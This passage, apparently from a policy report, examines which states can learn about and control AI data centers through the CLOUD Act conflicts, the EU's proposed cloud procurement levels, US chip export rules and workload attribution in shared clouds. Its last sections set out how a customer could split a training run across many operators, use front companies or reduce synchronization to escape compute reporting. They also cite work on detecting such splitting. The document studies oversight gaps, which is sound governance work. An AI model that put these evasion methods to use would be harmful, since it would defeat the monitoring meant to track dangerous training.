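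Most model weights are probably not personal data, so Article 48 often won't protect them. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, may protect them. It requires cloud companies to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU when that access would break EU or national law. China's Data Security Law is broader and forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without government approval.

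### One conflict, from demand to penalty

Suppose an American cloud company runs data centers in Paris, where a French medical firm trains a model on patient records. American prosecutors suspect the firm of defrauding US customers. They obtain a warrant for its stored training data and serve it on the cloud company's American parent, along with an order not to tell the firm.

The parent's engineers can retrieve the files without leaving the United States, unless the firm has encrypted them and holds the only keys. The files contain patients' personal data, so Article 48 applies, and their commercial information may come under the blocking statute. The 14-day objection is unavailable because France has no executive agreement with the United States. The company instead asks the judge to consider comity and to require prosecutors to request the files through the treaty between the two countries.

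A foreign company that cited its home state's law to resist an American court order would probably lose. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the French blocking statute did not deprive American courts of the power to order a party to produce evidence. American judges have since tended to discount the statute because France seldom enforces it. If the company still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to produce records from China, where the law restricted disclosure. A year at that rate would cost about $18 million, and a judge can raise the fine until the company complies.

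If the company complies, it faces the French penalties. The €90,000 fine under the blocking statute is trivial for a hyperscaler, though the prison term might worry a manager in Paris. For a company with a turnover of $300 billion, a GDPR fine of 4% would be $12 billion, more than 600 times the year of contempt fines.

On paper, the host can punish the parent more severely than the home state can, which is awkward for the nominal view. But France can do so only if it learns of the transfer, which might take years or never happen, while the American prosecutors know immediately whether the company has obeyed them. European regulators have imposed very large fines for transfers they knew about. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for routinely sending Europeans' data to the United States, a practice Meta did not hide. A single disclosure under a secrecy order is far harder to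 detect. The measurement view seems right that a host does better when it can detect disobedience.

### Microsoft's testimony in the French Senate

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath on June 10, 2025, before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux replied that he could not guarantee it, but said that such a transfer had never occurred. He also said that Microsoft challenges demands it considers unfounded.

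The first statement is strong evidence because it hurt Microsoft's sales pitch to the officials who buy its services. It also follows from the law, since a French subsidiary cannot promise that its American parent will disobey an American court. The second statement is useful because Microsoft would know how often it had received such demands, and a false statement under oath carries penalties. But it is harder to check, because judges often seal the court files that outsiders would need to confirm it. A clean record up to June 2025 also doesn't guarantee anything about later demands.

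Together, the two statements suggest that European government data faces a serious legal risk of American access, but that such access has so far been rare and perhaps had never happened at Microsoft by then. European governments tend to stress the legal risk, while American officials tend to stress how rare access has been. The legal risk is probably the better guide for a host deciding where to keep its most sensitive data, because demands could become common without any change in the law.

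### OVHcloud and the Canadian order

A Canadian case involving the French cloud company OVHcloud reverses the usual roles. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* reports that in April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police issued an order for data on four internet addresses at OVH servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Canadian privacy lawyer David Fraser writes on privacylawyer.ca (2025) that the order came from a national security investigation and covered customers' identities and metadata, but not the content of communications. A government would need roughly this data to find out who had rented a particular machine.

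Heise online's *Canadian Court* reports, citing court documents, that OVH's Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the data. On September 25, 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice nevertheless ordered the French parent to produce it, reasoning that OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it operates globally and offers services there.

Obeying the Canadian production order could put OVH in breach of the French blocking statute, while refusing can bring a fine of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars. Canada and France have a legal assistance treaty that would have avoided the conflict. According to european.cloud (2025), France was willing to cooperate through legal channels, but the RCMP and prosecutors insisted on direct disclosure. OVH challenged the order in Ontario's Superior Court of Justice, arguing that Canada should not make citizens of friendly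 states commit crimes at home when the treaty offers an alternative. Fraser thinks the decision stretched an earlier precedent too far. It is unclear whether the higher court has ruled.

Canada is a host state here because OVH runs servers there, but the judge's reasoning did not depend on those servers. A company that only sold services to Canadians over the internet might have received the same order. The case therefore supports the view that a government can gain authority over a foreign operator through its market, and gives less support to the view that it can do so by hosting the operator's servers. It also weakens the idea that a host state can escape foreign demands by choosing a European operator, since the operator's customers abroad can expose it to other courts.

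### The EU's proposed assurance levels

European governments have started to use their purchasing power to reduce this exposure. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a regulation that would set one EU-wide standard for the cloud services governments buy. Three foreign hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, by the Commission's figures, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) describes the proposal's four "Union assurance levels" as follows. The last column is an inference from each level's requirements.

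| Level | Main requirements | Who assesses the service | Could an American-owned operator qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, customer data kept there, basic security and governance | The provider itself | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Infrastructure and staff in the EU, safeguards against foreign access and influence | Independent auditor | Possibly, depending on how auditors treat the CLOUD Act |
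| 3 | Staff generally EU citizens, no control by a foreign country or company | Independent auditor | Only if the Commission grants its home country an exception |
| 4 | No foreign control, sensitive data only in the EU, effective control over critical software | Independent auditor | No |

Public bodies whose work has no bearing on public order would have to buy at level 1. Those in defense, policing, justice and other critical fields would need levels 2 to 4. Each member state would assess its own risks every two years, and a government that found its current provider inadequate would have at most 12 months to switch. Buyers could claim exceptions when no suitable service exists or the cost is disproportionate.

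The level 3 exception would be hard for the United States to get. A country qualifies only if it has no measures that let it obtain data in conflict with the Data Act, block the supply of advanced technology, or compel a provider to disrupt service or enforce foreign sanctions. Read literally, these tests would rule out the United States, which has the CLOUD Act, wide sanctions powers and export controls. But the Commission would decide, and it might read them more generously under pressure. According to EconoTimes, a Council progress report presents the proposal as keeping most of the market open to like-minded partners.

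The proposal would let regulators demand information, enter a provider's premises, copy records, question staff and impose fines. But only the EU country where the provider has its main establishment could use these powers. Microsoft's European headquarters is in Ireland, so if Sweden suspected a problem at a Microsoft site on its own soil, it would have to ask the Irish authorities to investigate and wait up to two months for an answer.

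These powers would also serve only to help check whether a cloud service deserves its assurance level, which a provider that doesn't sell to governments would not need. The law would help a European government keep its own data from Washington, but it would give that government almost no information about a private customer training a model in the same building.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council decide on it jointly, and the Council aims to adopt it in the last quarter of 2027. The Commission's internal review board doubted the evidence behind it. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records that the board gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion but cleared a version submitted on April 30, 2026, to proceed.

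### Washington's campaign against such rules

On November 23, 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (The News International, 2026) relays the account by Reuters, which saw the cable. Diplomats have until December 19 to raise the matter with their host governments. Rubio named the EU proposal, debates in Malaysia, and SecNumCloud, the French security certification behind the arrangement at S3NS. He said he worries that such policies will become rules that exclude American companies from public contracts.

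One argument the cable gives diplomats is that the American system has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and review by a judge. Those safeguards exist, but they protect a French or Malaysian customer less than a British one, because the special right to object depends on an executive agreement. The cable also says that many other countries have similar laws, and the OVHcloud order and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation support this. Rubio rejects comparison with Chinese law, which the cable describes as compelling disclosure to the state without due process or a right of appeal. Even if that distinction is sound, it does not help with a government that objects to any foreign access it hasn't approved.

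This was at least the fourth such directive in a year. An earlier one, in February, asked diplomats to track proposals to restrict cross-border data flows, according to CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Others opposed the EU's Digital Services Act and rumors that Washington could use a "kill switch" to turn off American technology abroad.

Washington's effort suggests that it sees procurement rules as a serious threat to American companies, which implies that hosts have some leverage. But that leverage comes mostly from market size. The EU can offer or withhold the business of 27 governments. Malaysia hosts large American data centers but has a much smaller public sector, so American companies would lose less by ignoring its preferences.

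## What US export licences reserve for Washington

In early December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government had asked Washington which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. His officials were struggling to enforce new American export rules because they lacked proper records of the chips' customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia evidently believes that Washington knows more about machines in the country than Malaysian officials do, which is plausible given how US export licences work.

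### How a licence follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Its rules attach to the goods, so they still apply after the first sale. They cover exports of controlled items from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country.

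Most AI chips never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other Asian firms build them into servers. American export law still covers them because TSMC's factories depend on American technology. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore needs the same licence as one from California.

If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 Nvidia H100s for a data center in Johor, later selling them to another Malaysian firm is an in-country transfer, and trucking them to Thailand is a re-export. In either case, the company must check whether Washington requires a licence for that buyer, country and use. If the original shipment needed a licence, its conditions may also set security standards for the building and require regular reports.

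A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and people who break them deliberately risk up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also cut a company off from American technology, which would probably hurt a firm that rents out Nvidia chips more than a fine would. Licence applications go to Washington, and the host state has no right to a copy. US law also keeps them from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them serves the national interest.

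### Conditions on foreign data centers before November 2026

American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800.

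Since November 17, 2023, US licence requirements have also depended on where a buyer's parent company is based. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needs a licence even for a site elsewhere. China is under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company building in Malaysia needs American permission for its chips, whatever Malaysian law allows.

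*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a 2024 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), let a data center operator apply once for approval of a site, after which American exporters could ship to it without seeking a licence each time. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the site had to meet high standards for physical security and cybersecurity. Applicants also had to give Washington information about their customers and agree to visits by American officials. Washington could also ask the host government for assurances about the site, even though it was on the host's own territory.

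In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many chips most countries could import and added a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that it also set rules for where buyers could deploy chips and how they had to secure them.

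Even companies shipping chips to 18 close partners, among them Germany, Japan and Norway, would have taken on duties to Washington. The receiving company would have had to promise not to transfer the chips outside that group, including by renting out remote access to them. According to JD Supra, the promise would have had to reach the Commerce Department before the first shipment if the chips' combined TPP exceeded 253,000,000, about 16,000 H100s.

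The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it continued to attach conditions to individual licences. That same month, the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said that both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Emirati and Saudi governments see the companies' reports to Washington.

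China provides the clearest sign that these conditions do not come from a host's consent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell chips such as the Nvidia H200 to Chinese buyers, case by case. Exporters must give the Commerce Department lists of certain remote users of the chips and confirm that the buyer checks its customers and secures its site, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. If the sales go ahead on these terms, Washington will hold partial customer lists for data centers inside China.

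The table sets out who tells Washington what under each arrangement, including the rule of November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who informs Washington | What Washington learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved data centers (2024) | The operator | Customers and site security |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | The company receiving the chips | Its promise not to move the chips, or sell access to them, outside a group of allies |
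| Gulf licences (2025) | The companies receiving the chips | Compliance with security and reporting terms, mostly unpublished |
| H200 sales to China (January 2026) | The exporter | Certain remote users, the buyer's customer checks and site security |
| November 2026 rule: renting to customers from embargoed countries | Whoever needs the licence, which can be the data center's owner or operator | The customer and the planned service |
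| November 2026 rule: American companies in five listed countries | The exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Deliveries to American-owned users |

None of the published rules requires anyone to send the host a copy.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import chips could often rent access to them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over a cloud was not an export, which the Commerce Department reaffirmed in 2014. A Malaysian-owned data center could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a firm in Shanghai use them remotely.

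BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center, "wherever located", that will provide significant computing power to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. By its wording, the rule covers shipments to a data center in Norway that serves such customers, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries. The restriction applies when the sender knows of this use, and under US export rules a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability and ignores it.

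Computing power counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 759 of them exceed the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia sells its GB200 systems in racks of 72 chips rated at roughly 40,000 each, so four racks fall just below the threshold and five exceed it.

Even at peak speed, 759 H100s would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could adapt an existing model or serve one to a great many users. The Commerce Department set the threshold this low partly because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

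An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing for customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest. It is less clear whether several small customers count together. The rule's introduction refers to computing supplied to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would count all the customers together.

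The licence duty can also arise long after delivery. If the Johor company imports its 1,000 H100s for local banks and later rents them all to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the 15.8 million TPP total exceeds the threshold and the company needs a licence. The duty can fall on the data center's owner, its operator or anyone else making the transfer, even a party with no role in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the duty, because the rule drops the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content.

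Data centers that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future shipments. The Commerce Department will decide case by case. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals were lawful. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend rentals that its host state permitted and Washington had seemed to permit.

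The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand H100s for this purpose without a licence. But those chips can also train a language model, so the operator needs some idea of what the customer is doing with them as well as who it is.

### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

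The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand more strictly than most other hosts. Washington sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning chips sent there may end up with forbidden users. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter any of the five countries or change hands within them, whoever the customers are.

The requirement does not apply to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports as the rule requires. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor with only a report, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a licence and wait. The exemption covers only this requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers in Johor.

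This gives the five hosts a reason to prefer American operators, since other projects may have trouble getting chips. It also means that replacing an American operator with a local one would do less to reduce a host's dependence on the United States, because the local firm would need Washington's approval for its equipment, including any chips it bought from the departing operator.

### Weights no longer need their own licence

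The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Sanctions and the restrictions on helping foreign military and weapons programs remain, but the November rule adds no new licence requirement for weights. An American developer can therefore copy an unreleased model to a server in Norway without the licence that the Diffusion Rule would in some cases have required.

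If the control had remained, a developer ordered to show its weights to officials in a host state such as Brazil could have replied that it first needed a US export licence. Now it would have to cite trade secrecy or its contracts, or simply refuse. Washington can still use export controls on chips to influence who trains large models abroad.

### What a host may still demand

US export rules do not stop a host's officials from entering a data center, counting the servers or writing down serial numbers. American law treats the inspection of an item as an export only if it reveals controlled technology or source code, and looking at closed servers in a rack reveals neither. Asking an engineer to explain the chips' design would be riskier, because the explanation could reveal controlled technology. A security plan agreed with Washington might restrict who can enter certain rooms. The operator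 would then have to choose between breaching the plan and turning away an inspector, and the host might not know that the plan existed.

A host has less freedom to move the chips. If Malaysia ordered an operator to give 500 H100s to a public university, the handover would be an in-country transfer, which now needs an American licence. The same order in Germany would usually not need one, unless an earlier licence had set conditions on those chips. The Malaysian order might be valid in a Malaysian court, but an operator that obeyed it without a licence could lose its supply of new chips. A government that took the machines by force would not seek a licence, but Washington could retaliate by refusing future shipments.

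Malaysia could get much the same benefit by leaving the chips where they are and requiring operators to rent part of their capacity to local universities at a fixed price. The rule's limits on remote access concern customers from embargoed countries, so they don't prevent a host from doing this. A host that wants computing for its researchers should therefore probably ask for computer time, which the American rules leave largely to the operator and the host.

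US officials also need the host state's consent to inspect a site, as any state's officials do when they carry out official checks in another country. The Commerce Department posts export control officers at American embassies, and they visit companies to confirm that goods have reached the right user and remain there. An operator can agree to such visits as a condition of its licence, but it cannot consent on behalf of the host government. In China, commerce ministry officials arrange the visits and go along.

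A host government can refuse a check, but the consequences fall mostly on its companies. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, Washington can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After 60 more days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which usually means a near-total cutoff. In December 2022, Washington took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after Beijing allowed checks, and it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had not. Few hosts that want more chips would refuse a check.

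The veto also matters less when the operator is American. Washington can order Microsoft in the United States to produce its records for Johor, and US export rules require companies to keep such records for five years. If Malaysia refused to admit an export control officer, Washington could not compare those records with the machines, but it could still get the records.

### Malaysia as the enforcer

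Malaysia was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling before Washington published the rule. Bankers had put about half of the financing deals for new data centers on hold, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The sector has drawn nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Johari told operators to comply.

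He gave that instruction without knowing exactly what it involved. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia was asking Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data center services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated what it wanted. The Commerce Department might not be the only office with the answers, because according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

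Two weeks later the government took a firmer tone. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. The rule is most demanding for those other investors, because only American companies are exempt from its new requirement for Malaysia. But Malaysia cannot make Nvidia ship chips without a licence, so Anwar could only decline to help enforce the limits.

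In the rule's text, Washington warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. These threats partly support the nominal view, since they show Washington trying to direct what a host does on its own territory. They also show how much Washington needs the host, because American officials would have less reason to threaten governments that look away if they could see every re-export and change of customer themselves.

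The host's own powers are most useful at the border. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and enforcement agencies would help review shipments. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required 30 days' notice before anyone sends American AI chips out of the country. That rule helps with chips that leave through official channels, but officials cannot learn from it which company in Johor received a server, who rents it now or whether the renter has a Chinese parent.

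In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Lying to a supplier can be fraud under Singapore's own law, so the prosecutors did not need to enforce American export law. A host can do the same whenever a buyer has made a false statement on its territory, but its prosecutors have to learn of the lie.

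### Records a host could ask for

American rules may still leave a host better informed. To comply with the November rule, data centers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in Macau or embargoed countries. Otherwise, a landlord or small cloud company might never have asked who owned a customer with a Singapore address. Once the operator has this information, the host can use its own law to order the operator to hand it over. The Stored Communications Act would not prevent that, nor would the confidentiality rules for licence applications, which restrict what the American government releases.

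Malaysia could require every data center, as a condition of its operating permit, to send the trade ministry a copy of whatever it files with Washington about Malaysian sites. This would add little work for operators, who would already have prepared the documents. It would also give Johari much of what he asked Washington for, at least for chips whose reports are filed by importers or operators under Malaysian jurisdiction. The requirement would not cover reports held by American exporters, and a licence might forbid an operator to share its security plan. No host appears to have adopted such a requirement.

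A copy would also let the host see a customer's total across operators, which no single operator can. The American threshold applies to a data center or to linked data centers. If a Chinese customer rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators in Johor, it would have 2,800 chips, but each operator could truthfully report that the customer was below the threshold. A ministry with all four customer lists could add up the chips, provided the lists included figures for customers below the threshold.

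The weakness is that the questions reflect Washington's concerns, which are whether a customer has ties to an embargoed country, whether the chips are where they should be and whether the site is secure. A host worried about AI safety would also want to know if an American developer were training a dangerous model in Johor, but for that customer the November rule asks for little beyond a report that the chips arrived. A host that wants records of the developer's work will have to write its own rule.

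## Tying workloads to customers in shared clouds

Workload attribution means establishing which customer ran which computation, and what kind of computation it was. Before a host state can write a rule for this, it has to know which records exist and who keeps them. On a campus that serves a single developer, the customer is obvious. In a shared cloud, officials would have to follow a chain of records that the operator keeps mostly for its own billing and maintenance.

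### How a cloud divides its machines

An AI server usually holds eight chips. Ordinary cloud customers rent virtual machines, which work like separate computers but can share one server through software called a hypervisor. Customers who train large models more often rent whole servers, hundreds at a time. In both cases, a scheduler in the control plane assigns the work to whichever physical machines are free, and can restart it on another if one breaks. An inspector who records a server's serial number therefore can't rely on it to identify the customer, because a different customer may be using the machine later that day.

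Customers work through accounts, and a large company may have hundreds of them, often one per team. Some customers are resellers, which rent computing capacity in bulk and rent it out again under their own names. The operator bills the reseller and may never learn who the end users are.

Customers can also move work out of the country within hours. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, so a customer can stop a job in Johor, copy the checkpoint to Tokyo and continue there. If the customer keeps the same account, the operator can follow the move. Officials in Johor might notice only that the site was using less electricity.

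To get from a machine to the people who benefit from its work, an investigator needs five kinds of record.

| What the investigator needs to know | Where the answer is | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which server is in the rack | Serial numbers, import papers | Operator or landlord, and the host if it inspects the site or keeps good customs records |
| Which virtual machine ran on that server | Scheduler's logs | Operator |
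| Which account used that virtual machine | Account and usage logs | Operator |
| Which company paid for the account | Contract, invoices, identity documents | Operator or reseller |
| Who really owns that company | Ownership registers and declarations | Authorities where the company is registered, if anyone |

A host that gets nothing from the operator has only the top row. Even if its company register names the owners of every local firm, it doesn't know which firm to look up without the middle rows. Malaysia's request to Washington for a list of chip importers suggests that a host can be missing the top row too.

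### What operators record

In 2024 Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of the records cloud companies keep on their customers, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies. The most reliable records are billing data, such as which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify these, because the operator supplied the hardware. Names, addresses and login locations are much easier to fake. Operators therefore tend to be more certain of how much computing an account used than of who was behind it.

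Operators also measure power use and the traffic between servers to keep the equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer can distort these readings, but probably only by slowing its own work. Operators design their systems so that they generally can't inspect customers' code and data.

The number of chips a customer uses, multiplied by the hours they run, sets an upper limit on the size of any training run, whatever the customer claims. Determining whether the customer was training at all takes more judgment. Heim and colleagues cite software that correctly identified the type of AI job 95% of the time in a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

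Software for detecting training has since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using readings that Nvidia chips already provide. When they tried to disguise training, the software's accuracy on the hardest cases fell well below that. Their jobs used at most eight chips, so the result may not carry over to a run on thousands.

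### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was reportedly held at Microsoft's data center in Middenmeer, the Netherlands. The case concerned storage rather than AI training, but it is the best-documented example of a host and an operator trying to find out what a foreign customer was doing.

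Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology twice, interviewing dozens of employees. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. After the *Guardian* article, it hired a law firm to investigate again.

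A Dutch member of parliament asked the government whether the recordings were in Middenmeer. The economic affairs minister could not tell, according to the September 23 reply in the Dutch lower house's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Operators have no duty to report what type of data they store, and Microsoft could not confirm it either when the ministry asked. The minister also had no legal power to investigate data that third parties keep in a data center, although prosecutors could act if they suspected a crime.

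The minister added that the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from requiring hosting companies to search generally for signs of illegal activity. Ireland, not the Netherlands, enforces that law against Microsoft.

Two days later, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He said they had relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the customer's files. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the files, and Microsoft has a commercial reason to make it, but it fits with how little the company knew in May. Smith also thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft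 could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft always knew who the customer was and could work out how much storage it used and where, but it learned what the storage might be for from a newspaper. The Dutch government knew less than Microsoft throughout, and learned that the Israeli ministry was using Dutch storage only from Microsoft's own findings. Microsoft's final update, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, and if it did, the new operator may have had to start from the beginning.

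### One training run at three operators

Suppose an American company, operator A, runs a 50-megawatt shared site in Johor. An H100 needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of server, network and cooling power, so the site can power about 28,000 chips. With twenty customers, the average is about 1,400 chips each. Suppose also that Malaysia requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded.

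A company registered in Singapore rents 4,000 chips from operator A for 100 days. It rents another 4,000 from operator B, an American company in Thailand, and 4,000 from operator C, a Malaysian company in Johor. It uses all of them to train one model.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, each operator's 4,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 8.64 million seconds. The whole run uses 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold.

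| Observer | What it sees without asking | What it could get by ordering operators to hand over records | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A site in Johor drawing up to 50 megawatts | A's and C's shares, 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total | B's share |
| Each operator | Its own share, signs of training, regular traffic with outside addresses | Nothing | The other two shares |
| United States | Usually nothing | A's and B's shares, 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total | C's share |

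Malaysia and the United States would each find two of the three shares and conclude that the customer was below the threshold. They would have to combine their findings to learn that it was not. The United States would have a better chance of finding out if the customer had a Chinese parent, because all three operators would be well above the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. That rule would not apply if the parent were Norwegian.

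Both governments would also need a reason to ask. The customer uses about 7 of the Johor site's 50 megawatts, and that share can't be identified from the site's total.

### Detecting a split run

The customer in this example is doing compute structuring, named after the practice of splitting a bank deposit so that no single payment is large enough to report. To catch it, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that each operator mark a job as possible training if it is large, fast or closely connected between servers. A job could count as large from about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that pieces of a bigger run are marked too.

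A program would then add up each customer's marked jobs, both those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total passed the legal threshold, or if the work was going fast enough to reach it in about three years. They argue that disguising a training run would not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that the run needs.

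Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes only about 1,000 H100s, so under the speed test operator A would flag the customer from its own records alone. But it might also flag many of its other customers, since they rent 1,400 chips on average. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer unnecessary inspections to a missed training run, and they expect few companies to be able to afford runs this large. That expectation seems less safe for a site like the one in Johor, where an inspector might have ten or fifteen customers to question.

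A more careful customer could rent 700 chips from each of about seventeen operators and pass the speed test at every one, so only the operators' combined records would reveal the training run. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, which would keep record sharing manageable, but many more companies can supply 700 chips.

Their argument therefore depends on operators reporting large jobs, and who ordered them, to one another or to a central body. They describe this as "only partially implemented" and consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. The argument also depends on operators identifying customers correctly. The program starts from a customer's identity, so if three front companies with the same hidden owner each rented a share, it would treat them as three customers.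 Rahman and Tajdari add that each operator must be able to recognize training on its own chips.

Traffic between the sites could reveal the customer even if the names did not match. Suppose the model has 400 billion weights stored in two bytes each, or 800 gigabytes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized their sites once every 38 minutes. At that pace, without compression, each site would send about 2.8 gigabits per second, or some 3,000 terabytes in 100 days.

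An operator looking at one account would find such regular traffic odd, since training runs normally exchange little data with the outside world. A telecom carrier, which the host can question more easily, would see a small part of a large data center's traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that the customer could also blur the pattern by synchronizing less often.

Traffic is almost no help if the customer trains at one operator after another, because the customer then has to move the 800 gigabytes of weights only twice, and they fit on a portable drive. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would also fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and merge them at the end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if training across many sites keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically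 detect the largest runs.

### What Singapore and Malaysia learned, and from whom

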